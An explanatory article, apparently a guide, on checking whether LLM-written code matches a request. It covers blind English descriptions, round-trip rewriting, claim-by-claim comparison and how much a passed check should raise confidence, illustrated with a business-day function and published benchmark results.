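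In one pair, both patches were supposed to print the last two digits of a year. Without the template, the model assumed that one of them used Python's built-in `format()` function and judged the two equivalent. With the template, it looked up the definition and found that the file had its own function called `format`, which would make that patch crash. An explaining session that sees only the pasted code cannot look anything up, so the prompt above asks it to say when it lacks the code for something. Even with the template, the model sometimes skipped part of a trace, guessed what a library function did from its name, or noticed a difference and wrongly dismissed it.

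It is harder to decide whether to tell the session that the code contains a bug. A warning may make it read more carefully, but the person running the check doesn't know whether there is a bug. If the code is correct, a session that expects a mistake may invent one, and the person may then reject correct code. It seems safer to get the description first, and then ask separately whether anything in the code looks like a mistake. The model can then use what it knows about the usual program to look for errors, without having described the usual program instead of the actual code.

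None of these experiments tested which prompt wording keeps the most errors in a description. Khatib and colleagues used a single prompt, and Ugare and Chandra measured judgements about patches. The advice to ask for behaviour and line numbers is therefore plausible but untested in this exact setting. Fixed rules for translating code into English would leave less room for guessing. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) reports that English descriptions of behaviour can expose most of the bugs it examined.

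### Following one week through the code

A concrete example can expose an error that a general description glides over. The person can give the session two dates and ask it to go through the code day by day, writing down each value. There is no need to explain why those dates are interesting, and doing so might give away the request. For 1 June to 7 June 2026, a correct trace of the faulty function looks like this:

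| Date | Weekday number | 6 or more? | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 to Friday 5 June | 0 to 4 | No | 5 |
| Saturday 6 June | 5 | No | 6 |
| Sunday 7 June | 6 | Yes, so skip it | 6 |

To fill in the Saturday row, the session has to compare 5 with 6, a step it could avoid by just writing "skips weekends". The person should choose the dates, because a session that has already decided the function counts business days may choose only dates from Monday to Friday, which would hide the error.

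A model's trace is only a prediction of what the code will do. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) tested how well 15 open models could work out the results of compression programs without running them. The test went from a text to its compressed form and back, without going through an English description.

The simplest program used run-length encoding, which replaces a run of repeated characters with the character and a count. QwQ-32B, the best model at compressing text this way, gave exactly the right result in 32% of its answers. None of the 15 models compressed a single text correctly with Huffman coding, which gives common characters shorter codes. When Maveli and colleagues had models criticise and revise their answers to another compression task, most of the improvement came in the first round.

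The largest of these models has about 33 billion parameters, and some of the texts were several hundred characters long, so a leading model of late 2026 should find a seven-day loop much easier. But there is little reason to rely on a trace when running the function gives the actual answer. If the trace ends in 5 and the function returns 6, the session has misread the code, and its description shouldn't be trusted either.

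### Turning the description back into code

A person can test a trace by running the program, and can test the whole description with a similar comparison. They give the description to another new session, ask that session to write a program from it, and run the old and new programs on the same inputs. Different outputs are a sign that the description lost some of the old program's behavior.

The idea comes from *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, which uses it to score models. The definition is

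RTC(x) = E_y [ E_x̂ [ sim(x̂, x) ] ], where y ~ M(x) and x̂ ~ M⁻¹(y)

Here *x* is the original program, *M* is the model that describes it, and *y* is a description *M* might write. *M⁻¹*, which can be the same model with a different prompt, turns a description back into code, and *x̂* is the new program. *sim* measures whether the two programs behave alike. In its simplest form, it is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. *E* is an average over the possible new programs and then over the possible descriptions.

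Nobody can collect every possible description, so in practice the score is an average over a few samples:

RTC(x) ≈ (sum of sim(x̂, x) over all new programs) / (N_f × N_b)

*N_f* is the number of descriptions and *N_b* is the number of new programs per description. The experiments mostly used three descriptions with one program from each, and measured similarity with the original project's tests. In one example, Gemini Pro's first description left out an `if` condition, its second included it, and its third was wrong. Only the second led to code that passed the tests, so the score was 1/3.

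The business-day function can produce the same score. Suppose one session writes that it "counts every day except Sunday" and two others write that it "counts business days", all adding that both dates are included. From either of the last two descriptions, a new session would probably write something like this:

```python
from datetime import timedelta

def function2(date1, date2):
    total = 0
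    for n in range((date2 - date1).days + 1):
        if (date1 + timedelta(days=n)).weekday() < 5:
            total += 1
    return total
```

For the first week of June, the results are:

| Description | Original program | New program | sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Counts every day except Sunday" | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| "Counts business days" | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| "Counts business days" | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The estimated round-trip correctness is again 1/3, but the individual rows are more useful than the average. They suggest giving the judge the first description, so that the judge can see that it conflicts with the request. As with the trace, the choice of dates matters, because on Monday to Friday alone every program returns 5 and all three descriptions appear sound.

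The session that writes the new program should get a neutral function name and the order and type of the inputs, but not the name `business_days`. If the original function is correct, a session could write a matching one from that name alone, and even an empty description would pass. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* controls for this effect with forward lift, which is the round-trip score minus the score the rewriting model gets when a generic instruction replaces the description. On one set of Python problems, Gemini Pro scored 34.8% with a lift of 19.6 points, so it scored 15.2% with only the generic instruction and the code that was already there.

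### Reading the result

Programs can match even when the description is wrong. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), which concerns code for designing hardware, points out that two translation errors can cancel out. If a model describes an adder as a multiplier, then writes an adder when asked for a multiplier, the new circuit matches the original despite the wrong description. In the business-day example, an explaining session that wrongly treats Saturday as day 6 could describe `>= 6` as "skips Saturdays and Sundays", and a new session that makes the same mistake could turn that back into `>= 6`. Both programs would return 6. Using a different company's model to write the new program makes such shared errors less likely.

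A description that merely repeats the code in words would also pass the round trip, even if the judge cannot understand it, because the round trip only tests whether the description contains the information.

Differences are even harder to interpret, because the session that writes the new program makes mistakes of its own. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (Hamidi, Richter and colleagues, 2026) uses these mistakes to create faulty variants of a program, which developers can use to check whether their tests are thorough. GPT-4o mini described 40 faulty methods from real Python projects and wrote ten new versions of each. With a prompt for a broad description of the purpose, only 0.25% of the new versions behaved like the original in every test, and with a prompt for a precise description of "implementation details and specific behavior", only 2% did. About 30% of the new versions failed when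 run.

In one case, the original method checked whether a comment began with any of several punctuation marks. The description lost that information by not listing the marks, and the new method checked for different ones. But many methods in real projects depend on code elsewhere, and a session that has never seen that code can easily rewrite them incorrectly even from a good description. Khatib and colleagues similarly decided against rewriting code in their experiment because they feared that errors in the new code would obscure whether the description had captured a small change. The test is therefore best kept for short functions that work on their own. When code is deeply embedded in a project, a difference is so likely that it is weak evidence of a bad description.

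When the two programs disagree about a short function, the person can take an input on which they differ and work out what the answer should be according to the description. If the description implies the original program's answer, the new program is probably wrong. If it implies neither answer, it is too vague, and the person needs a more detailed description. For example, "counts business days" implies 5 for the first week of June, but the original program returned 6. The description is wrong about what the code does, but it matches the request, so the code is wrong too.

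## Comparing the description with the request

The judge compares the request with the blind description. Asking whether they mean roughly the same thing is a poor way to find an error, because a wrong program usually does most of what was requested. For example, a request to count business days between two dates, including both, differs from the description "Counts Monday to Saturday between two dates, including both" only on Saturday. The judge is more likely to notice this difference if it breaks both texts into single claims and looks for each claim's counterpart in the other text.

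### Splitting the texts into claims

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well coding agents write automatic checks from written specifications. For this test, a model split each specification into small claims, each a requirement that a program could violate without violating another. By that rule, "including both dates" contains two claims, because a function could include the first date and leave out the last. "Business days" contains at least three: Monday to Friday count, Saturdays don't, and Sundays don't.

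*SpecGuardBench* required each claim to come from the specification, not the code. The person running the check should likewise write down what "business days" means before reading the description. Someone who reads "Monday to Saturday" first may decide that is what they meant.

Some wording is too vague for a judge to check. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026), a report on an industrial system, gives "random", "strong" and "instantly" as examples. Unless the system can tie such a word to a measurable condition, it records a problem with the requirement and does not create a rule. The word "fast" in a request for a business-day function needs to be flagged in the same way, because a judge would have to invent a limit to rule on it.

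### Sorting the claims

Each claim then goes into one of four groups. It is *matched* if both texts contain it and *contradicted* if the two texts cannot both be true. It is *missing from the code* if only the request contains it, and *added by the code* if only the description does. With an accurate description, the faulty function comes out like this:

| Subject | Request | Description | Group |
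|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Two dates | Two dates | Matched |
| Result | A count | A whole number | Matched |
| Monday to Friday | Count | Count | Matched |
| Saturday | Does not count | Counts | Contradicted |
| Sunday | Does not count | Does not count | Matched |
| First date | Included | Included | Matched |
| Last date | Included | Included | Matched |
| Dates in reverse order | Not mentioned | Returns 0 without a warning | Added by the code |

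Six of the eight rows match, so a judge going by overall similarity could easily approve the function, even though the contradiction on Saturdays is enough to reject it.

Sorting also helps with vague descriptions. For example, "counts business days" leaves the Saturday row empty, and the judge should write "not stated" there instead of assuming that the code follows the usual meaning of the phrase. The code may lack the behaviour, or the session may have failed to mention it. The person can find out by asking another new session, "Which days of the week does this code count?" Asking "Does it skip Saturdays?" would give away the expected answer. Sorting cannot help if the session wrongly reports that the code skips both Saturdays and Sundays, because then every row matches.

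*DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) sorts the differences between code and its documentation in almost the same way. It calls a contradiction a direct mismatch. In one project, the documentation gave the return value as the highest index plus 1, but the code returned the index without adding 1. An over-promise is documented behaviour that the code lacks, and an under-promise is behaviour in the code that the documentation leaves out.

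The distinction matters because models readily report under-promises. With ordinary prompts, GPT-4.1 flagged between 82% and 91% of functions from real projects as inconsistent with their documentation, often because the documentation omitted a detail. Documentation is supposed to be shorter than code, so most of these reports were useless. Xu and colleagues had a model categorise the differences and kept only mismatches and over-promises. In one experiment, the share of flagged functions fell from 98% to 14%, and F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.77. Their method also changed how the model worked through each function, so the sorting may not account for all of the improvement. In a wider test across four programming languages, more than a third of the remaining flags were still wrong.

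A one-line request leaves out far more than documentation does, so a judge who counts everything in the description that the request didn't mention as an error will reject nearly everything. The judge should list these additions separately, since whether they matter depends on what the person wanted.

A judge can also reduce the whole comparison to one score, but the matches may then outweigh a single serious error. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) translates a formal statement about a program back into English and has a model compare the clauses of both texts in each direction. The model gives a score from −1 for complete conflict to 1 for perfect agreement, and a statement passes if the average of eight scores is at least 0.6. In one example, an item could be inserted into a list at any position up to and including the list's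 current length. A candidate statement that excluded the last position scored 0.525. The judge had found the error, but the score was only 0.075 below the threshold, so a longer text with one wrong boundary might well pass.

### Whether the judge should see the code

A *direct judge* is a model that receives both the request and the code and checks whether they agree. It needs no explaining session, so a bad description cannot mislead it. But a request such as "count the business days" may bias the model toward interpreting the code as counting business days, even when the code does something else.

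The *claimcheck* experiments compare the two designs for formal specifications. Amster and colleagues split the work into two calls. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 receives a specification and any context needed to read it, but not the requirement, and describes in English what the specification guarantees. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares this description with the requirement, without seeing the specification. It marks the pair as confirmed or disputed and names any discrepancy.

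In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element of an array. The specification contained `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which keeps everything except the last element. Haiku wrote that the result contained "all elements except the last one", and Sonnet disputed the pair because the specification removed an element from the wrong end.

The benchmark has 3,234 rows, each with an English requirement and a formal counterpart. Of these, 362 are contracts in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets its stated conditions. The others are competition theorems written for the proof assistants Lean (1,296), Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656). The requirement and its formal counterpart agree in 1,854 rows. The other 1,380 are defective, mostly because a deliberate change to one or the other made them disagree.

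On benchmarks built by damaging correct pairs, a judge can do well by noticing which texts look edited, without understanding what they mean. To prevent this, Amster and colleagues included 1,029 controls, which are edits that leave the meaning unchanged. For instance, the contract for swapping two numbers has two guarantees, one for each number, and its control joins them with "and". A judge that disputes every edited text is wrong about all the controls. The Dafny and Lean tools proved that each rewrite in those languages was equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, Amster and colleagues used only rewriting rules that are valid for any statement.

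Ordinary code also has harmless variants. A business-day function can skip weekends by checking either `weekday() >= 5` or `not weekday() < 5`. The two checks are equivalent, so a judge who rejects the second because it looks odd has not found an error.

The experiment scores judges by macro recall:

macro recall = (share of faithful rows confirmed + share of defective rows disputed) / 2

Macro recall is 100% minus the average of the check's false rejection rate and false acceptance rate. A judge that confirmed everything would be right on the 57% of rows that are faithful, but its macro recall would be only 50%. The table shows the results with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The guidance in the second row is the list that claimcheck's own judge receives, which covers rewrites that do not matter and mismatches to look for.

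| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct judge with the same guidance | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The two-step method gained 8.2 to 9.8 points over the plain direct judge. Its lead over a guided judge, which was a direct judge with the same list, was 4.2 to 6.0 points, so about half of the gain came from the guidance. On Dafny, the two-step method corrected 24 of the guided judge's errors and made 9 new ones. On Lean, it corrected 148 and made 91.

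Most of the gain over the guided judge came from fewer false rejections. On Lean, claimcheck disputed 88.4% of the defective rows, compared with 95.9% for the guided judge, so false acceptances rose from about 4% to about 12%. They rose by at most 3.3 points on Isabelle and Rocq, and fell slightly on Dafny. The increase is a weakness for anyone using the code check mainly to avoid accepting wrong programs. Macro recall gives both kinds of error equal weight, even though people look again at rejected programs and not at accepted ones.

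### What each model should see

Hiding the requirement from the describer helped expose errors. When Amster and colleagues let Haiku see the requirement, the share of defective rows that the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. The judge still confirmed at least as many faithful rows as before, so macro recall fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points. This is what one would expect if the describer had begun to repeat the requirement, since descriptions of code that nearly met it would then seem to match it, as descriptions of correct code already did.

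Showing the judge the specification as well as the description lowered macro recall by 1.4 to 4.5 points, because the judge disputed more faithful rows. On Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, the share of faithful rows it confirmed fell by 9.9 to 12.0 points. Since macro recall fell by less than half as much, the judge must have caught slightly more of the defective rows. Someone who worries mainly about false acceptances might find that a reasonable trade.

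Without the description, the same judge compared the requirement with the specification and scored 2.8 to 6.0 points lower than when it also saw the description. This put it below the guided direct judge in every language. Removing some of the harmless rewrites from the guidance made almost no difference, which suggests that listing them did not simply give away the answers to the controls.

A single prompt can also ask one model to describe the code and then compare the description with the requirement. This is convenient, but the requirement is already in the prompt when the model writes its description. In an early test of the tool on 36 pairs, Amster and colleagues got 104 of 108 verdicts right with two separate steps and 31 of 36 with one prompt. The test was small and used different combinations of models for the two methods, so it adds little to the October results.

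The advantage of two steps also depends on the judge. Amster and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other models, using only the version in which the judge also sees the specification. The table gives the lowest and highest macro recall across the four languages, with Sonnet 4.6 included for comparison.

| Judge | Direct | Direct with guidance | Two steps, judge also sees the specification |
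|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.7–69.0 | 69.7–84.0 | 82.0–87.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 54.7–75.1 | 54.3–80.3 | 77.9–83.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6–84.0 | 83.0–88.9 | 83.5–91.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4–94.8 | 92.2–95.6 | 92.8–96.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna gained at least 18.6 points over its direct verdicts in every language. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, ended within a point of its guided direct verdicts in every language. It could apparently read the formal text well enough without a translation. Hiding the specification from Gemini might have produced a small gain, as it did with Sonnet, but Gemini had little room to improve. With a leading model of late 2026, a blind description may therefore add little accuracy on tasks like these, though it still lets people who cannot read code make the comparison themselves.

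These experiments provide only indirect evidence about ordinary code. Amster and colleagues tested short specifications and theorem statements, and removed the program bodies from the Dafny rows so that the models could not guess the intent from the implementation. A specification states what must be true of the result, but a model describing a program has to work this out from the steps and can get it wrong, which may reduce the advantage of using two calls. Many of the defects were also easy to spot, since 92% of those in Isabelle and 83% of those in Rocq were the opposite of the correct statement. In the Mathesis project's earlier comparison on Lean statements, the direct judge did better.

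### Direct judges that reject correct code

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested direct judges on ordinary Python. They took more than 700 programming tasks from three benchmarks, paired each with a correct and a buggy program, and asked five models whether each program met the task's requirement. In one prompt they asked only for a yes or no. In another they also asked for an explanation, and in a third they asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program.

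The table shows the results for the three commercial models on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. The last column gives macro recall, calculated from the two error rates, so that a fall in one rate is not mistaken for an improvement when the other rises by as much.

| Model and task | False acceptances | False rejections | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 2.4% | 26.2% | 85.7 |
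| GPT-4o, verdict and explanation | 0% | 58.5% | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o, verdict, explanation and fix | 0% | 73.2% | 63.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict only | 2.4% | 26.2% | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict and explanation | 1.2% | 34.1% | 82.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict, explanation and fix | 0.6% | 36.0% | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, verdict only | 8.5% | 25.6% | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, verdict and explanation | 7.3% | 23.2% | 84.7 |
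| Gemini 2.0 Flash, verdict, explanation and fix | 5.5% | 34.1% | 80.2 |

Even with the simplest prompt, each of these models rejected about a quarter of the correct programs. Asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix eliminated its few false acceptances, but it then rejected nearly three quarters of the correct programs. It would look perfect if measured only by the bugs it caught, but rejecting so many correct programs makes it almost useless as a filter.

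Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five models, also became stricter, but far less so. On MBPP, however, another set of short tasks, it rejected 58.5% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, while GPT-4o rejected 35.9%. The small open models did worse, with Llama 3.1 8B rejecting more than half of the correct HumanEval programs under every prompt. When Jin and Chen ran the longest prompt again for a later experiment, Claude's false rejection rate on HumanEval was 46.0% instead of 36.0%, so differences of a few points between models mean little. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to current models.

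The longest prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation and the fix. A model that answers without first reasoning had already given its verdict when it began to explain, so the explanation could not have improved it. The request to find and repair a fault seems to have biased the models toward reporting one. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, point out that the request for a fix also changed the format of the answer, so this experiment cannot separate the two effects.

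The reasons that the models gave for rejecting correct code are useful for designing a better judge. Jin and Chen classified 4,190 of them:

| Reason for rejecting correct code | Share |
|---|---|
| The logic is wrong, often without an example | 48.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the task did not contain | 14.1% |
| A boundary is wrong, such as "less than" instead of "at most" | 13.2% |
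| The code breaks a requirement that the model had misread | 11.7% |

If the judge has to quote the part of the request that the code violates, it is easy to expose a requirement the judge invented. False claims about logic or boundary conditions are easier to expose if the judge has to name an input and the wrong result it produces. Jin and Chen recommend both, though they did not test a prompt that asks for them.

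They did test a way of checking rejections by running code. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran the original and the fixed version on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote. If the original passed and the fix either behaved the same way or failed, they overturned the rejection. GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval fell from 70.7% to 23.2%, while its false acceptances rose from zero to 1.8%.

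A verdict can also conflict with the explanation next to it. When GPT-4o contradicted itself, it usually rejected a program that its explanation treated as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash usually did the opposite, answering yes and then pointing out a defect. Even correct rejections often came with the wrong diagnosis. GPT-4o identified the kind of bug in only 59.1% of the HumanEval programs that it rightly rejected. A person using a model as the judge should therefore read the sorted claims as well as the verdict.

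### When the code becomes the standard

Seeing the code can also make a model too lenient, as the experiments with newer agents in *SpecGuardBench* show. Zhong and colleagues gave coding agents one requirement from a real Python project and code that was meant to satisfy it. They told the agents to follow the requirement, not the code, and to write checks that accept every program meeting the requirement and reject any that violates it. They ran each of 100 tasks twice, once with correct code and once with code that violated the requirement in a way the project's own tests had missed.

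Claude Opus 5 wrote checks that caught the violation in 66% of tasks when it could see correct code, but in 33% when it could see the faulty code. Seeing the faulty code also raised the share of tasks in which its checks rejected the correct program from 4% to 31%. In many cases, Opus had treated the faulty behaviour as the standard. When its checks rejected the code, it tended to conclude that the checks were wrong.

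GPT-5.6 Sol instead tended to find fault with correct code. Its detection rate fell only slightly, from 83% to 78%, but its checks rejected the correct program in 29% of tasks, up from 4%, because they enforced conditions that were not in the requirement. Across the four agents, the share of tasks in which the checks judged every program correctly fell by 19 to 31 percentage points.

These percentages do not carry over to a judge, because writing checks is harder than comparing two texts. But the code strongly influenced even recent models that were clearly told to ignore it, and a judge who never sees the code avoids that influence. Reading the description can still have some of the same effect, which is another reason to write down the request's claims first.

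### Wording the judge's instructions

Instructions such as "be strict" may only replace missed mismatches with false alarms. The original claimcheck prompt instructed the judge to be strict and to prefer flagging a mismatch. Amster and colleagues later replaced this with a plain question about whether the two texts express the same guarantee, but they changed other things at the same time, so nobody knows how much the new wording contributed.

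Outside code, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 designs for judging whether responses are accurate. Longer, more detailed prompts made the judges stricter with little change in accuracy. The leniency rate fell from 81.3% with the basic prompt to 52.4% with the longest. Two designs that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time on ambiguous items.

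Earlier messages in a conversation can have a similar effect. Mazaheri and Mazaheri asked three models to check solutions to maths problems. When the conversation already contained a completed check and repair of a different problem, false alarms fell by 2.8 to 11.5 points compared with an unrelated exchange of similar length. The models had become less likely to report an error, but not detectably better at telling right from wrong. It is therefore sensible to give the judge its own new session, without any earlier repairs.

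Asking a model to compare the code's behaviour with the request looks more promising than asking it to be strict. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, had models summarise what the requirement asked for, describe what the code did, and then compare the two point by point. GPT-4o recognised 85.4% of correct HumanEval programs this way, up from 52.4% when it gave only a verdict. On MBPP its gain was much smaller, from 63.7% to 68.9%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash got worse. The experiment contained only correct programs, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 100%, and the results don't show whether the comparison also let more bugs through.

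The evidence for comparing clauses is modest as well. Liu and colleagues measured how well several methods ranked correct formal statements above incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A direct judge scored 0.622, a simple comparison with a back-translation 0.610, and their two-way comparison of clauses 0.618. Adding context, such as input names and documentation, to the two-way comparison raised its score to 0.659, the best result overall but still much closer to chance than to perfect. On a small set of deliberately buggy programs, adding context lowered its score from 0.600 to 0.510.

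With those limits in mind, a prompt for the judge might read:

> Text A states what somebody wants a program to do. Text B describes what a program does. Split A into the smallest claims that could be true or false separately. For each one, quote the words in B that agree with it or contradict it, or write "not stated". Do not fill gaps in B by guessing. Then list anything in B that has no counterpart in A, without counting it as an error. Ignore differences in wording and order. For each contradiction, give an example input and the result each text implies. Do not suggest a fix.

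Text A should include the person's own definition of any term that matters, such as "business days are Monday to Friday". Text B sometimes needs a line of context, such as how Python numbers the days of the week. Facts about Python are safe to add, but code comments about the function's purpose are not.

For the faulty function, the judge should quote "counts Monday to Saturday" as contradicting the claim that Saturdays do not count. It could then suggest Saturday 6 June 2026 as both the first and the last date, for which Text A implies a result of 0 and Text B implies 1. If the person runs the function on that date and it returns 1, the contradiction is real.

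## How much a match should raise confidence

When the judge finds no contradiction between the request and the blind description, the chance that the code is correct depends on how often the check passes correct code, how often it passes incorrect code, and how much of the model's code is correct before checking.

### From a match to a probability

Let *p* be the share of programs that are right before the check, *r* the false rejection rate and *f* the false acceptance rate. Bayes' theorem gives

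P(right | match) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f]

The numerator is the share of all programs that are right and pass. The denominator is that share plus the share of all programs that are wrong and pass.

Suppose 70 of 100 programs are right and a check accepts all 70. If it rejects 40% of the 30 wrong programs, it accepts the other 18, so a match means the code has a 70/88 chance of being right, or about 80%. If it rejects 70% of them, it accepts only 9, and the chance is 70/79, or about 89%. Amster and colleagues report that, on Dafny contracts, claimcheck accepted 91.7% of the faithful rows and rejected 94.5% of the defective ones. If 70% of programs were right, those rates would give about 97.5%.

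The starting figure of 70% is an assumption, and changing it changes everything else:

| Right before the check | Accepts all right code, rejects 40% of wrong | Accepts all right code, rejects 70% of wrong | claimcheck's Dafny rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 59% | 88% |
| 70% | 80% | 89% | 97.5% |
| 95% | 97% | 98% | 99.7% |

A person rarely knows which row applies, because a model that gets nearly every short date function right may get few long payroll programs right. The bottom row may also be too optimistic. The few mistakes a strong model still makes are probably harder to notice, so *f* may rise with *p*.

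The same formula is simpler in odds:

odds after a match = odds before × (1 − r) / f

The last fraction is the factor by which a match multiplies the odds that the code is correct. It is about 1.7 for the check that rejects 40% of wrong code, 3.3 for the one that rejects 70%, and 16.7 at claimcheck's rates. For a judge who approves everything it is 1, so a match leaves the odds unchanged. False acceptances matter more than false rejections to someone relying on a match. Halving the rate of false acceptances doubles the odds, but removing all of claimcheck's false rejections would raise them by only 9%.

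### Why 97.5% does not carry over to ordinary code

Claimcheck's describer read contracts, which are probably easier to describe accurately than programs are. The contracts were also short and came from 62 textbook programs. Each program had an English description precise enough to determine the output for every input, and few people write requests that precisely.

The errors were artificial too. The 182 defective rows came from deliberate edits, and in 62 of them the edit was to the English requirement. Unlike a person checking a business-day function, the judge also had its list of likely errors and harmless rewrites, which Amster and colleagues had adapted to how they built each part of the benchmark.

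Most importantly, the describing model had not written the contracts, and their defects did not come from misunderstandings it could share. When one model writes the code and then describes it, some of its mistakes will appear in both the code and the description.

Khatib and colleagues' results with GPT-5.2 are a somewhat better guide, since its explanations revealed 85.3% of the changes made to short Python programs. If a judge noticed all of those changes and never rejected correct code, a match would raise confidence that the code is correct from 70% to about 94%. The 94% figure is still optimistic, because the researchers knew that each program had been changed, and the changes were again deliberate.

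### Clover's six checks

Sun and colleagues measured both error rates in 2023 with GPT-4. Their system, Clover, works on programs that come in three forms: the code, an English docstring, and annotations, which are a formal specification in Dafny. First, Dafny tries to prove that the code satisfies the annotations. For the other five checks, GPT-4 rebuilds one form from another:

- code from the annotations
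- code from the docstring
- annotations from the docstring
- a docstring from the annotations
- a docstring from the code

Clover compares old and new code on five inputs, uses Dafny to try to prove that old and new annotations are equivalent, and uses GPT-4 to check whether two docstrings describe the same behaviour. A program must pass all six checks.

Sun and colleagues tried this on 60 correct textbook programs and 240 altered versions. With one attempt at each check, Clover accepted 45 of the correct programs (75%). With ten attempts, only one of which had to succeed, it accepted 52 (87%). It accepted none of the altered versions in either case.

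The zero false acceptances are weaker evidence than they appear, because only 60 of the altered versions had wrong code. A system that wrongly accepted 5% of such programs would still have about a one in 20 chance of accepting none of 60. At that rate, and with 87% of correct programs accepted, a pass would raise confidence that a program is correct from 70% to about 98%. Rebuilding the annotations from the docstring and having Dafny attempt a proof was enough to reject all 60 wrong programs, so the result didn't depend on comparing descriptions.

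Two of the six checks compare English with English. The table shows how many of 60 programs each one rejected when used alone, with one attempt.

| What Sun and colleagues altered | Docstring rebuilt from the code | Docstring rebuilt from the annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 |
| The docstring | 57 | 42 |
| The annotations | 0 (code and docstring still agree) | 24 |
| The code and the annotations | 43 | 42 |

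The last row is closest to the code check, because the docstring still describes what somebody wanted but the code does something else. Rebuilding the docstring from the code rejected 43 of those 60 programs (72%) and accepted 58 of the 60 correct ones (97%). If code had a 70% chance of being correct beforehand, a match would raise that to about 89%. The test used an old model and tiny programs, but it is one of the few direct measurements of both rates for descriptions of code.

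The 40% to 70% range used earlier comes from the right-hand column, which covers specifications rather than code. The lower end is uncertain because Sun and colleagues report a count of 24 of 60, which is 40%, but give the percentage as 60%. Their separate table of acceptance rates also implies 60%.

In the left-hand column, the second and last rows both cover cases where the judge had a docstring that did not fit the code, yet the check rejected 57 programs when the docstring was wrong and only 43 when the code was wrong. GPT-4 may have described some of the wrong programs as if they were right, which would hide the mismatch, but this is only a guess because the alterations also differed. Sun and colleagues mostly blame the judge, because GPT-4 tended to accept two docstrings that did not contradict each other, even if one left something out.

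Checking in the opposite direction caught more wrong programs. GPT-4 wrote a new program from the docstring, and Clover compared the two programs' outputs. This check alone rejected 58 of the 60 wrong programs, but also 11 of the 60 correct ones, mostly because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny.

Clover did well on programs that Sun and colleagues had not written. They tested it on 33 programs from a public collection, choosing ones it could handle. Clover accepted 24, all correct, and rejected nine, six of which were faulty. Most of the faults were contradictions between the docstring and the formal conditions, such as a docstring that allowed an empty array when the conditions did not.

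### When a direct judge did better

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion from claimcheck. They had models translate Chinese university entrance exam problems into Lean, and people labelled which translations were faithful. They compared two automatic checks, both using DeepSeek-V3. One was a direct judge that saw the problem and the Lean statement together. The other was a round trip, in which the model translated the Lean back into English and compared the two English texts. They also tested their own method, LeanScorer.

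| Check | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

The direct judge has the higher F1, but the round trip's precision is 20 points higher. If precision here means the share of accepted statements that were faithful, it is the probability we are trying to calculate. For every 100 faithful statements, the direct judge accepted all 100 along with about 37 unfaithful ones, while the round trip accepted 50 along with about 4 unfaithful ones. The round trip is therefore better for someone who wants to trust a match, although it rejects half of the faithful statements.

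Yu and colleagues do not say outright whether "positive" means a faithful statement or an unfaithful one. They later mention that false positives could have let bad statements through to the prover, which supports the first reading. They also write that the round trip missed many inconsistencies, which fits the second. If the second is right, the round trip caught only half of the unfaithful statements, and its matches deserve much less trust.

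On the first reading, the two experiments differ mainly in how the round trip treated faithful statements. Claimcheck accepted more of them than its direct judge did, whereas the round trip in *Mathesis* rejected half. Several differences could explain this:

- Claimcheck told its models which rewrites leave the meaning unchanged. Without that help, a judge may reject a faithful statement because its back-translation sounds unfamiliar.
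- Exam problems often have many conditions, and each one is another chance for the back-translation to lose or reword something.
- The judge prompt that Yu and colleagues print asks the model to match the components of the two texts and reason step by step. Claimcheck's plain direct judge could only answer yes or no.
- Yu and colleagues tested mistakes that models had really made, while claimcheck's were planted.

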